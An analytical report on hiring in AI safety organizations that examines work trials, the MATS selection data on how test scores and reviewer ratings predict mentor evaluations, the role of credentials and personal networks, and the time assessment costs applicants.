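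Employers can also spread the work out. Automattic's standard trial takes 25 to 40 hours for most jobs, and candidates set their own timetable. At eight hours a week, that is three to five weeks of evenings and weekends. The employer gets several rounds of feedback and revision without the candidate having to leave their current job. If the work is remote, people can often do it from a country where they already have the right to work, which avoids some visa problems.

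Part-time trials have their own drawbacks. Candidates do the work when they are tired, some employment contracts forbid outside work, and carers often have the least free time in the evenings. Research can also suffer when people do it two hours at a time. A remote candidate learns less about what the office is like, which weakens one of the best arguments for having a trial.

Some employers are flexible about the trial. FAR.AI may find other ways to test people who aren't available for one. Lightcone, which runs the online forum LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley, normally holds a trial of one to two weeks, followed by an extended trial of one to three months. But it is willing to negotiate, and acknowledges in *Lightcone is hiring* that people who would have to leave a job need a firmer offer.

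ARC hires some people without a trial, but holds them to a significantly higher standard. In 2023 it expected to do this only for people whose research record was easy to evaluate. It is reasonable to want other evidence from someone who skips the trial, but the higher standard also applies to people who can't leave their jobs, whatever their ability. Ten weeks fits into many universities' summer breaks, so students and academics can often visit without giving anything up, while a software engineer with a mortgage usually can't.

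A small paid project can also replace a formal trial. METR once invited people to register for possible future work, using a form modelled on one its operations lead had created elsewhere. He had used the earlier form to find someone for a small project, and that person later became a leader at a prominent effective-altruist organization. This is only one example, and METR presumably chose it because it turned out well. But both sides risk little in such a project, and the candidate gets paid and has something to show for it even if no job follows.

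An employer that offers several trial formats has to keep the comparison fair, because someone who works for four weeks has more chances to impress than someone who works for one. The employer could judge everyone on their first 40 hours and use any later work only to plan how to support the people it hires.

A trial of two to five days is probably enough for engineers and others whose work gives quick results. The case for a long trial is strongest in open-ended research, provided that people who don't get the job still gain something from it. For example, a visitor who leaves ARC after ten weeks has at least done supervised research during that time. Where a job is mostly the employer's routine work, it would be fairer to make an ordinary offer with a review after three months and a promise of severance if it doesn't work out.

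## How well do these assessments predict performance in alignment research?

Most published figures from alignment organizations and effective-altruist nonprofits show whether test scores predict selection rather than good research. The figures on later performance come mainly from MATS, and many are close to zero. They cover small groups of people who had already passed a demanding selection process, so a figure near zero is weaker evidence against a test than it looks. Good evidence in favour of any particular test is also hard to find.

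### Where the MATS figures come from

*Autumn 2026*, a page on MATS's website, says that applicants may have to do interviews, work tests, coding assessments or writing samples, but doesn't discuss how well any of these predict performance. The figures come from the MATS selection analysis of 10 May 2026, a set of 31 short studies covering five cohorts. The analysis is unsigned and isn't on MATS's website. Whoever produced it had individual applicants' scores and ratings, with names removed, so the data almost certainly came from MATS, but the conclusions aren't necessarily MATS's official position.

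An AI agent probably did part of the MATS analysis, since the technical notes mention a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. The written conclusions sometimes contradict the tables, which are safer to rely on. For example, one conclusion is that applicants ranked by streams did visibly better on a policy writing test, but ranked and unranked applicants have the same average in the table, 3.2.

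### Coding scores and mentors' ratings

The clearest gap between selection and performance is in the CodeSignal scores from three earlier cohorts. The table gives the full results from MATS.

| Cohort | Applicants with a score | AUC for admission (95% interval) | Fellows with a score and a rating | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78) | 57 | −0.11 |
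| 8 | 894 | 0.70 (0.63 to 0.76) | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 924 | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.82) | 71 | 0.02 |

The AUCs are weaker evidence than they seem, because reviewers had the coding scores when they chose whom to admit. If reviewers relied on those scores, the scores would predict admission even if they measured nothing useful.

The average of the three correlations, weighted toward larger cohorts, is about −0.09. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.23 to 0.06, much narrower than the interval for any single cohort. Among people MATS admitted, then, better coders did not get noticeably better ratings.

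Mentors rated fellows on four qualities, including research execution and alignment with the mission. The coding score's correlations with research execution were −0.09, −0.08 and −0.04, and its correlations with mission alignment were −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. The analysis describes all these correlations as small and inconsistent, but the one with mission alignment was negative in every cohort, and stronger than the one with research execution. A likely explanation is that MATS admitted some weaker coders because they cared a lot about AI safety, and some people with less interest in safety because they coded well.

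### Why a correlation near zero doesn't prove a test useless

Range restriction in the coding scores probably has only a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve, AUCs of this size imply that fellows' scores were about 90% as spread out as applicants' scores, which would shrink a correlation of 0.40 to about 0.37. Selecting people on several strengths at once can distort the result much more, by an amount that depends on how heavily the organization weights the test.

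In the earlier example, a fellowship admits the top 10% of applicants based on their coding and research scores, which correlate with performance at 0.30 and 0.60, respectively. The table uses the same example with different weights on the two scores.

| Weight on coding and research | Combined score's correlation with performance, all applicants | Coding score's correlation with performance, admitted fellows |
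|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.64 | −0.12 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.54 | −0.20 |

The coding test is equally good in all four rows. If the fellowship ignores the test, it looks valuable among fellows. If the fellowship gives it the best weight, one part coding to two parts research, the correlation among fellows almost disappears because selection has already used most of the information in the score. A clearly negative correlation suggests that the score had too much weight. The test still helps when coding and research are weighted equally, but if coding gets double weight, the fellowship would do better without the test.

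If MATS resembled this example, its average correlation of −0.09 could mean that it weighted the coding test slightly too heavily, or so heavily that dropping the test would have been an improvement. The correlation alone isn't enough to tell which.

Still, the data limit how well the test could predict ratings. If MATS's admission decisions as a whole correlated at 0.50 with later ratings, which is probably generous, the correlation of −0.09 implies that the coding score would have correlated with ratings at only about 0.10 had MATS admitted applicants at random. Even the top of the margin of error corresponds to only about 0.2.

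These data support the MATS analysis's recommendation to give the score less weight. They provide weaker support for dropping it altogether, because they include few people who can barely program.

### What the rest of the application predicts

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined the coding score with education, skills and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores. Across the three cohorts, these explained 8% (57 fellows), 34% (67 fellows) and 26% (55 fellows) of the variation in mentors' ratings. The analysis summarizes this as less than 25%, although two of the three figures are higher.

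Even so, the three figures probably overstate how much an application reveals, because a formula fitted to a small group partly matches chance differences between its members. The notes suggest that the formula used nine features in cohort 9. Nine features unrelated to the ratings would explain about 17% of the variation among 55 people. The standard correction for this reduces the three figures to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%.

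Human reviewers' judgements seem to be the most useful part of the application. MATS tested four of them, covering research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. These explained 16% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows in cohort 8 and 18% in cohort 9. After the same correction, both figures are about 12%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35. This is the best result in the analysis, and it is more impressive because it comes from people who had already got in. It would be more convincing if we knew the mentors hadn't seen the reviewers' scores.

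A language model did much worse. The counts of skills it placed at each of three levels explained 5% and 6% of the variation in ratings, or about 1% after correction. But this was only the first step of the automated scoring that MATS used in summer 2026. The full method may predict ratings better, but nobody had applied it to the earlier cohorts.

References added little to predictions of fellows' performance. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that the 32 fellows with a reference from an AI safety organization had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the other 54. Those with a reference from an academic in AI averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for the rest. Both gaps could easily be due to chance, given how many types of reference the analysis compared. Having a safety reference explained no further variation in ratings once reviewers' scores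 were taken into account. However, the analysis looked only at where referees worked, so a reference's content might still be informative.

The only published results for the research taste test are about selection. MATS reports that the test predicted streams' rankings with an AUC of 0.63, about the same as the composite score's 0.62 on the same people. Streams ranked 47% of the applicants who were in the top tier, 28% of those in the next, 21% of those in the third and 12% of those in the lowest. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that adding the test's first part to the composite raised the AUC by 0.05, with a margin of error that just includes zero.

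Mentors may have used the taste scores when choosing. Nobody has published a comparison of the scores with later work. The summer 2026 cohort had just started when the analysis came out, so its mentors hadn't rated anyone yet.

The five-hour take-home that Anthropic and OpenAI's stream used offers a check that doesn't depend on MATS's own scoring. MATS found a correlation of only 0.05 between take-home scores and the composite, so the two rank these applicants differently. Because the take-home is also a selection test, the correlation doesn't show which ranking better predicts research performance.

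MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* provides very weak evidence that applications predict which former fellows have published something. It reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 in four cohorts, but MATS tested its formula on the same people it had used to fit it, in groups of 21 to 87. By a rough calculation, five to nine features unrelated to publishing would reach AUCs of about 0.70 or more in such small groups. Reviewers' scores for past publications contributed most in the last two cohorts, which is plausible, since people who have published before are likely to do so again.

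### How good a yardstick are mentors' ratings?

All the results on ratings depend on whether mentors can tell who did well. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that one overall factor explained 60% to 69% of the variation in mentors' four ratings. If the ratings were unrelated, no factor would explain more than 25%.

This pattern could be a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow's work gives high marks for everything. It could also be partly real, because someone who knows more about AI safety may run better experiments. Ratings from a single mentor aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Either way, the ratings are poorly suited to validating a specific test. A coding test, for example, should predict how well someone builds experiments better than it predicts how committed they are to the mission, but that difference is hard to detect if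 mentors' marks for the two rise and fall together.

The mentors also chose the fellows and supervised their projects. A fellow may get a low rating because the project was badly chosen or because the fellow and mentor didn't get on. Mentors may be reluctant to admit that they picked the wrong person. They may also differ in strictness, so a 7 from a strict mentor could reflect better work than an 8 from a lenient one.

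Other measures of success don't agree with the ratings. Each fellow writes a research plan during the fellowship, and reviewers score it. According to MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, these scores correlated with mentors' ratings at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts of 72 to 98 fellows. The scores' correlations with whether a fellow later published were between −0.03 and 0.08. A selection test could therefore predict one measure of success but not another. Acceptance into MATS's funded extension wouldn't resolve this, because roughly 80% of fellows who apply are accepted.

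People also disagree about whether ratings have improved over time. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, wrote in the discussion under his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that mentor ratings, job placements and CodeSignal scores had "consistently increased", but said he had no plots ready. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* describes the ratings as remarkably stable, with averages of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 in cohorts 6 to 9.

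Kidd was writing before cohort 9 began, and the averages for the three previous cohorts show no upward trend. He may have been comparing those cohorts with ones before the sixth, which the analysis doesn't cover. But "stable" isn't quite right either, because 40% of fellows in cohort 9 had a rating of at least 8, compared with about 26% in the previous three cohorts combined. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The difference may come partly from the method, since MATS hadn't calculated an overall rating for cohort 9 and the analysis uses a constructed one.

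Rising CodeSignal scores are also weak evidence of better researchers if those scores don't predict how well fellows do. One critic in the discussion thought the typical participant was weaker than before and that many finished the programme unable to explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disputed this but agreed that more of MATS's mentors now care mainly about research execution. If mentors' priorities have changed, a rating of 8 may not mean what it did a few years ago.

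### Reports from other organizations

The most detailed report from an employer is Hume's account of Anthropic's take-home test for performance engineers. Hume calls the test predictive because its first top scorer proved himself quickly, but that is only one person. If a third of the engineers Anthropic hired in other ways did equally well, even a useless test would have a one-in-three chance of picking someone that good.

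The strong engineers who joined straight from university are better evidence, because Anthropic might not have hired them without their scores. But Hume doesn't say how many high scorers turned out to be ordinary engineers. He also says that one of his most capable colleagues scored higher than any candidate on the latest version. Testing people whose work the employer already knows is a good way to check a test, but a larger group, such as 30 colleagues, would be more informative.

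The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) had data on even fewer people. Besides the work test correlations, it compared candidates' results on a cognitive test with their combined scores on everything else in the first three stages. The correlation was 0.19 for six research candidates and 0.79 for four operations candidates. With only four people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to almost 1. Both figures also come from comparing selection tests with each other, so they don't show how well the tests predict later work.

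*Predictors of success in hiring CEA's Full-Stack Engineer* tested whether facts from applicants' CVs predicted who would pass each stage of hiring at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Only eight of the 85 applicants passed the trial task, far too few to test six predictors at once. The trial task was also just a step in hiring, so the results don't show who would have been a good engineer.

An effective-altruist student group at Yale interviewed applicants for its introductory fellowship. McCurdy and Woodside compared the interview scores with how involved participants later became in the group, from dropping out to becoming its president. The correlations in four rounds between spring 2019 and summer 2020 were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. Each round admitted only about 15 people, and the combined results are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.2.

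A commenter compared the analysis to studying professional basketball players, whose height doesn't predict their pay well even though teams are right to prefer tall people. McCurdy and Woodside replied that in some rounds they had rejected few applicants. In each of the two spring rounds they interviewed 22 people and admitted about 15, so if they admitted strictly by score, this selection would have reduced a correlation of 0.30 only to about 0.21. The reply is fair, but a sample of 15 is too small to distinguish a correlation of 0.21 from zero.

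The group decided to accept everyone above a basic standard if it had room. This makes sense for a discussion course, where one more participant adds little work, but a research fellowship with a limited number of mentors can't do the same. Involvement in a student group is also very different from doing good research.

Larger programmes outside alignment have also struggled to predict performance. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied MD-PhD programmes, which train people as both doctors and scientists. None of the information they had about applicants predicted how well students did in the programme or how much research they did afterwards, even when they compared only the top and bottom fifths. The study can't show how rejected applicants would have done, but it suggests that the weak results at MATS aren't peculiar to alignment or to one badly designed test.

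### A study that could settle the matter

The easiest way to avoid these distortions is to test applicants without using the scores to select them. A fellowship could pay its finalists to take a new test, then keep the scores hidden until it has judged the work of those it admits. If the test correlates at 0.30 with performance and is unrelated to whatever the fellowship selects on, about 85 fellows would give an 80% chance of detecting the relationship. If the fellowship admitted the top 10% on the test, it would need about 475. MATS places about 120 fellows per cohort, so a single cohort could be enough only if the scores didn't decide who got in.

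The fellowship would also need a better measure of performance. It should decide what counts as success before anyone looks at the test scores. Two outside researchers could then judge each fellow's final work without knowing the fellow's name, mentor or test score. Mentors could still give ratings, but the analysis should compare fellows who had the same mentor, so that differences in strictness don't distort the result. Specific questions, such as what the fellow did when an experiment failed, would probably help more than a general skill score.

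Some results take longer to appear. MATS found that about six months after their fellowship, only 14% of former fellows from cohort 9 had published anything, compared with at least 62% from cohort 6 after about two years. The same outside researchers should therefore review everyone's work again after 18 months or more.

The study should also include rejected applicants and compare them with each other, because comparing them with fellows would mix the effect of selection with the effect of several months of mentoring. If rejected applicants with higher scores later do more good research than those with lower scores, the test is measuring something useful, including among people the fellowship doesn't normally observe. The researchers could judge the research from public papers and code without needing many survey replies, though they would miss confidential work.

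A test is harder to study when an organization already uses it and doesn't want to ignore the results. A fellowship could fill some places by lottery from among applicants close to the pass mark. Mentors might object, because they volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with. As a compromise, each mentor could name two or three candidates they would be equally happy to take, and the fellowship could draw one at random. This does little harm if the mentor really has no preference. However, those candidates may have such similar scores that the fellowship learns little about the test. It would learn more by drawing from a wider group, but with a greater risk of admitting someone less suitable.

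Small employers could pool their results if they gave the same test and measured performance the same way. With 240 people, the margin of error around a correlation is about plus or minus 0.13, compared with about 0.6 for an employer that has hired ten. Employers could also test their current researchers first, as Hume did with his colleague, which would produce an answer within weeks. However, staff who already know the work may do better on a realistic test than equally able outsiders.

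MATS could do a first check of its taste test by comparing fellows' scores with their mentors' ratings. It has scores for many of the applicants it considered for summer 2026, and by now it should have ratings for those it admitted. Some streams used the scores to choose fellows, so a correlation near zero would be hard to interpret, but a clearly positive one would be the first direct evidence that a short test of research taste predicts anything beyond who gets selected.

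## How much do credentials and personal networks decide?

Personal contacts can help a candidate at every stage of hiring, while credentials such as degrees and famous past employers matter mainly when someone reads the CV. Before taking a test, a candidate has to hear about the job and decide to apply, which may depend on whether anyone encourages them. At many employers, someone then reads their CV and decides whether they go further. Later, the employer may give a reference more weight because it knows and trusts the referee.

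### Hearing about a job and being encouraged to apply

Open Philanthropy advertised its 2018 analyst jobs on a podcast and social media, wrote to university departments and contacted promising people directly. Muehlhauser later reported how the strongest applicants had found the jobs. The table adds 95% intervals in brackets.

| Group | Came through several sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks | Might not have applied without its encouragement |
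|---|---|---|
| 58 best performers on work tests | 90% (79% to 95%) | 26% (16% to 38%) |
| 17 people invited to a trial | At least 10, or 59% (36% to 78%) | 7, or 41% (22% to 64%) |
| 5 people hired | At least 2, or 40% (12% to 77%) | 3, or 60% (23% to 88%) |

None of the 58 came through cold outreach, but Muehlhauser didn't say how the other applicants had heard about the job, so we can't tell how well open recruitment worked. If 90% of the others also came through the networks, having contacts made no difference to test results. If only half did, people from the networks were nine times as likely as others to reach the top group. The lack of anyone from cold outreach could be chance if few people applied that way. If cold outreach produced 2% of applicants, there would be a 31% chance of finding none among the best 58, but if it produced 10%, the chance would be about 0.2%.

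The figures on encouragement are more useful, although they depend on Muehlhauser's judgement. He counted anyone he thought had at least a 25% chance of not applying without encouragement. If the chance was exactly 25% for each of the three hires, encouragement brought in less than one extra hire on average, but it could have brought in all three. The Effective Altruism Foundation similarly had to persuade two of its four finalists to apply.

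Employers fill many senior jobs, and many jobs that go to their contacts, without posting them, according to *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, an unsigned count of openings at eight AI safety organizations. It doesn't estimate how many jobs are filled this way. Of the openings it counted, only 6% were accessible to people early in their careers. For generalists, who work in areas such as operations, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concludes that personal connections seem to be the most promising way in.

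The British civil service normally has to hire through open competition, but UK AISI may now appoint some people by exception, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). UK AISI asked the Commission, its regulator, for help in 2024 because the specialists it wanted expect to start work about a week after applying. It still has to put the people it appoints this way through technical and behavioural interviews, and the Commission publishes the more senior appointments. These safeguards check whether the person can do the job, but not whether someone who never heard about it would have done it better.

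### What a CV predicts

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) invited 48 of the 85 applicants for its engineering job to an interview, and eight eventually passed the trial task. The table shows how facts from applicants' CVs related to success, as odds ratios with 95% intervals. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means the odds of passing double, which would raise a 50% chance to 67%.

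| Fact from the CV | Passing the first screen | Passing the trial task |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra year of experience | 1.01 (0.95 to 1.08) | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.03) |
| "Senior" in a past job title (17 applicants) | 2.23 (0.70 to 7.99) | 0.81 (0.04 to 7.19) |
| "Manager" in a past job title (14 applicants) | 0.50 (0.14 to 1.67) | 0.90 (0.04 to 7.09) |
| Worked at one of the largest technology companies (7 applicants) | 1.92 (0.37 to 14.55) | 2.04 (0.09 to 20.83) |
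| Each step up in highest degree | 1.10 (0.52 to 2.36) | 0.82 (0.19 to 2.85) |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these facts clearly helped or hurt. CEA's conclusion that traditional qualifications had almost no correlation with getting an offer is too strong, because even the most precise estimate, for experience at the first screen, is compatible with ten extra years either cutting the odds by 40% or more than doubling them. The data do show that CEA's staff didn't simply pick the people with the most impressive CVs, since some candidates from prestigious employers failed and some with little experience or formal education succeeded.

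Involvement in effective altruism had a clearer relationship with success in CEA's hiring process. AK. and Ben West studied 492 applicants for eight jobs, including the engineering one, in *Does participation in Effective Altruism predict success when applying to CEA?* (2022). Applicants ticked which of 11 activities they had taken part in, such as leading a local group. Each extra activity multiplied the odds of passing the screening interview by 1.21 and the trial task by 1.17. Applicants who had attended the movement's main conference or a similar retreat had about 2.5 times the odds of passing the first screen (p < 0.01) and 2.3 times the odds for the trial task (p < 0.05).

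AK. and West published no confidence intervals. If the p-value for the trial task was between 0.01 and 0.05, the true odds ratio could be anywhere from just above 1 to 4 or more. Their count of people who passed the first screen also does not match the percentage beside it, so the data warrant some caution.

The trial task result doesn't show that conference-goers did better work, because the analysis counted everyone CEA had rejected earlier as failing the task. Their whole advantage could have come from the first screen, where staff could probably see which activities applicants had ticked. Many of the jobs also involved running effective altruism groups or programmes, so experience of the movement was relevant in a way it wouldn't be for an alignment researcher. AK. and West advise hiring managers not to filter strongly on involvement in the movement.

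MATS has two analyses of people closer to alignment research. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, level of education didn't consistently predict mentors' ratings of fellows. In *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants listed was almost useless for predicting whom streams would rank, with an AUC of 0.53 (0.50 to 0.55). In such a count, one serious research project adds much the same as one short course.

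### What UK AISI says and what it asks for

In its listing for the Control Red Team, UK AISI writes, "We are less interested in credentials as such". It welcomes a computer science degree or a first-author conference paper as evidence, but requires neither and won't accept either as a substitute for the abilities it lists.

However, the things it calls highly desirable include olympiad-level results, a place on an AI safety research programme (or equivalent evidence of independent research) and existing relationships with researchers in the field. A fellowship that admits one applicant in 20 is itself a credential, and outsiders lack those relationships.

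Other teams at UK AISI want different evidence. The *Misuse Red Team* listing, which had the same closing date, gives peer-reviewed papers at top machine-learning conferences or journals as an example of what a suitable candidate might have. In its June 2026 listing for *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, UK AISI accepts blog posts and other public work in place of papers, and counts training at MATS or a similar programme as a useful signal for scientists.

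None of these listings requires a degree, and neither does UK AISI's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, but candidates for that job must live in the UK and obtain security clearances that typically require about five and then ten years of residence. A biologist who moved to London last year would be unlikely to qualify, whatever their publications. UK AISI's statement therefore seems accurate about degrees, but it doesn't mean that background is irrelevant.

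### Whose reference employers trust

In its late 2025 interviews, MATS found that employers relied most on having worked with a candidate directly or hearing about them from a trusted colleague, which they found more informative than credentials, interviews or publications. They had too few senior researchers to supervise new staff, so they felt they couldn't risk a bad hire. They gave little weight to generic academic recommendations because, as MATS reports, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

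MATS has an interest in this finding, since its fellowship gives people this kind of reference. But other fields rely on recommendations too. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) found that subjective ratings and recommendation letters mattered more than test scores in admissions to economics PhD programmes.

The unsigned MATS selection analysis has figures on where referees work. The table combines summer 2026 admissions, from MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, with mentors' ratings of fellows in an earlier cohort, from MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*. It includes only the types of referee that at least nine of those fellows had.

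| Where the referee works | Ranked by a stream, with such a reference | Ranked by a stream, without | Difference in mentors' ratings, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organization | 19.6% | 7.2% | +0.33 (32 fellows with, 54 without) |
| University, AI | 11.3% | 7.1% | −0.49 (40 with, 46 without) |
| AI company | 10.2% | 8.3% | −0.33 (21 with, 65 without) |
| University, other sciences | 9.7% | 8.3% | +0.52 (9 with, 77 without) |
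| University, social sciences, humanities or policy | 10.3% | 8.4% | 0.00 (10 with, 76 without) |

MATS streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a reference from an AI safety organization (95% interval about 15% to 25%), compared with 7.2% of other applicants. The second group includes 412 people with no reference on record, many of whom MATS had filtered out before they reached that part of the application. Without them, the group's rate rises to 8.9%. Among empirical applicants who reached the streams, having a safety reference only weakly predicted being ranked, with an AUC of 0.57 (0.53 to 0.61), where 0.5 is chance.

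The link with performance is weaker still. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, the interval around the 0.33-point difference runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.9. But fellows had already passed a strict selection, so one would expect a weak link even if these references were informative.

The ratings offer a rough check for favouritism. If MATS had favoured applicants with safety references beyond their merits, those it admitted should have been rated lower than the other fellows. They were rated slightly higher, so the ratings show no sign of favouritism. The check would miss favouritism that affected only the last few places, and mentors may give more generous ratings to fellows who share their contacts. References from academics in AI look more doubtful, because applicants who had them were more likely to be selected but received lower ratings as fellows. That would fit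 the complaint about professors, though the difference in ratings could be due to chance.

### The argument against closed circles

Critics of hiring through networks make an argument with several parts:

1. People hear about jobs, and get encouragement to apply, mainly through contacts.
2. People's contacts tend to resemble them in background and opinions.
3. Employers therefore see too few outsiders and judge those they do see more harshly.
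4. Some of those outsiders would do better work than the people employers hire.

If all four are true, the field is unfair to outsiders and also loses good research.

The evidence that contacts matter is fairly good for Open Philanthropy and for generalist jobs, but for alignment researchers it comes mostly from what hiring managers say.

The evidence about similar opinions is more direct. MATS asked applicants for summer 2026 to put AI risks in order and scored how closely their order matched a reference order. Streams ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth for agreement and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Agreement may partly reflect knowledge, since someone who has studied the field will probably know which risks its researchers take most seriously. But an informed person who disagreed would also have lost points. MATS has described a "chain of trust" in which it selects advisors,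 who select mentors, who select fellows, so any slight preference for like-minded people could add up from one step to the next.

*The Cost of a Closed Loop*, an essay by a pseudonymous product designer, makes the argument about gender. The author asks readers to work out what referrals do to a movement that is 70% male if three out of four people refer candidates of their own gender. Taken literally, these numbers give a surprising answer:

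0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60.

Men would make up 60% of the people referred, so referrals would make the movement more balanced. But if the three-out-of-four figure describes people who know equal numbers of men and women, the same preference would make about 74% of referrals male in a movement where 70% of everyone's contacts are men. Referrals could therefore make the imbalance slightly worse, though they would hardly explain why only two of 31 technical employees are women at the company the author mentions.

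Outsiders don't always face harsher judgement once they apply. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men met mentors' standard over four cohorts combined. Women were only 24% of applicants with a recorded gender in the first of those cohorts and 31% in the last, so the gender imbalance at MATS seems to arise mostly before anyone reads an application. These figures don't cover other kinds of outsider, such as people who live far from the field's main cities.

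The claim about lost talent is the hardest to test, because nobody sees how rejected applicants, or people who never applied, would have done. The designer says one organization rejected them from its programmes three times in nine months while featuring their product in its fundraising material. This is suggestive, but the designer doesn't name the organization, and it could have liked the product and still had stronger applicants.

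Other evidence is mixed. Open Philanthropy had more than a hundred applicants with very strong résumés who seemed to share its mission, and it hired five, so a lack of applicants wasn't its main problem. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships admit fewer than 3% of applicants, yet some still leave places empty. It suggests that these fellowships may lose many of the most promising people for fairly random reasons, partly because reviewers have so little time for each application.

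A larger pool also helps less when the test is weak. The best of 100 applicants is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than the typical one, and the best of 200 is 2.7 better. An employer that picks the top scorer on a test with a correlation of 0.33 gains only a third of that difference from doubling the pool, or about 0.08 standard deviations. Excluding outsiders leads to a greater loss if they have skills or ideas that insiders lack.

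### What networks tell an employer

Defenders of networks reply that employers can learn useful things about candidates through them. A colleague who has supervised someone for ten weeks has seen how they handle setbacks, which no two-hour test can show. A candidate who has spent years around the field has also given some evidence of commitment, which BlueDot's hiring managers found hard to hire for. A commenter on *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* asked why an employer should run a full hiring round if people it trusts already consider someone very competent and experienced.

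There is a good case for relying on detailed references from people who have supervised the candidate, but a much weaker one for relying on friendship or attendance at the right conference. Easy signs of commitment can also mislead. Applicants to CEA who said they had chosen a job or degree on effective altruist principles had 0.39 times the odds of passing the trial task that other applicants had. West's explanation is that less involved people tick that box more readily, while committed people set themselves a higher standard.

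Through their networks, employers also learn a lot about insiders and little about everyone else. A comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety* argues that employers who aren't sure what good work looks like fear mistakes, and so favour people they already know. Whether this caution makes sense depends on how easily the employer can reverse a hiring decision.

Suppose an employer is choosing between a candidate from its network and an outsider, and expects each to perform as well as the next-best person available. It is fairly sure about the insider (a standard deviation of 0.3) and unsure about the outsider (0.9). A cautious employer will prefer the insider if it has to keep whomever it chooses. But if it can run a trial that reveals true performance, and keep the person only if they beat the next-best candidate, it gains 0.12 on average by trying the insider and 0.36 by trying the outsider.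 An employer that uses trials therefore has a reason to give some of them to people nobody in its network knows. Real trials are less accurate and take up supervisors' time, so the advantage would be smaller in practice.

### What could make hiring fairer

Blind grading can stop a grader from favouring a friend, but it affects only people who have already applied. Open Philanthropy graded its work tests blind and still found it difficult to keep a diverse group of candidates, because too few people from underrepresented backgrounds had applied. MATS introduced a more centralized and partly blind review in summer 2026. The share of women who met mentors' standard fell from 10.2% in the previous cohort to 7.0%, while the share of men fell from 9.3% to 8.3%. The uncertainty intervals overlap widely, so the data don't show that the new review helped or harmed women.

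Open calls let strangers apply, but Open Philanthropy's experience suggests that advertising alone may not attract the strongest ones. Personal encouragement seems to work better, and employers now give most of it to people they or their friends already know. They could encourage more strangers, for example by contacting people who have written good blog posts or replications. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that fellowships invite people who almost got into one programme to go straight to the second round of another, which would give a strong candidate more than one chance to get past a hurried reviewer.

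Considering a skills test before the CV probably helps people with unusual backgrounds the most, as long as the test measures something the job needs. Anthropic's performance team, for example, hired undergraduates based on their take-home results. But tests don't remove every advantage insiders have. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that streams ranked 15.2% of people who had applied before and 6.2% of first-timers. Among empirical applicants who reached the streams, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%, although the two groups had almost the same composite scores. Returning applicants may have improved or made contacts, or they may just have learned how to apply. Employers can reduce the advantage of knowing how to apply by publishing old tests and good sample answers.

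References are harder to make fair, because their value comes from knowing who wrote them. Some of the people MATS interviewed wanted every fellow to leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor, covering qualities such as research taste and independence. A fellow with few contacts could then show any employer what a well-known researcher thought of their work. Mentors would have to be willing to criticize fellows, or the evaluations would soon become as uninformative as professors' recommendation letters. The evaluations also wouldn't help people who can't get into a fellowship. Some interviewees also suggested four-week work trials, which could assess four to five times as many people as a normal fellowship but would produce less research.

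The easiest improvement would be to ask every applicant how they heard about the job and whether anyone encouraged them to apply, and to hide the answers from graders. An employer could then compare how often applicants from each source pass its tests, and later how well those it hires do in the job.

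## What does assessment cost applicants and organizations?

Applicants for a job or fellowship may spend from an hour to more than a week of full-time work being assessed, usually without getting a place. Employers see only the hours their own staff spend, so a hiring process can seem to take little time to the people who run it even when it takes applicants a great deal.

### The hours

One applicant to MATS's summer 2024 cohort, who had unusually many interviews, including nine in one week, tracked 31 hours of work on the application. Another applicant, who won a place for autumn 2026, estimated spending 35 to 40 hours, including 20 to 25 on written answers for nine streams and 10 on preparing for a single interview. They thought 24 hours would have been enough if they had applied to fewer streams and prepared more selectively.

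Most applicants spend far less. MATS says the general application should take one to two hours. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 804 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 reached the streams. The autumn applicant's lower estimate implies 16 hours of tests and written answers. If those 804 each spent that long, and everyone spent an hour and a half on the general application, applicants would have spent about 16,000 hours in total, or nearly 130 for each of the 126 offers. For comparison, a fellow working full-time puts in about 480 hours over a 12-week programme.

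The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) spent about 400 staff hours on 66 applications for two jobs, or about six hours per application. Some of that time went into designing the process, and EAF expected a later round to take about 250 hours.

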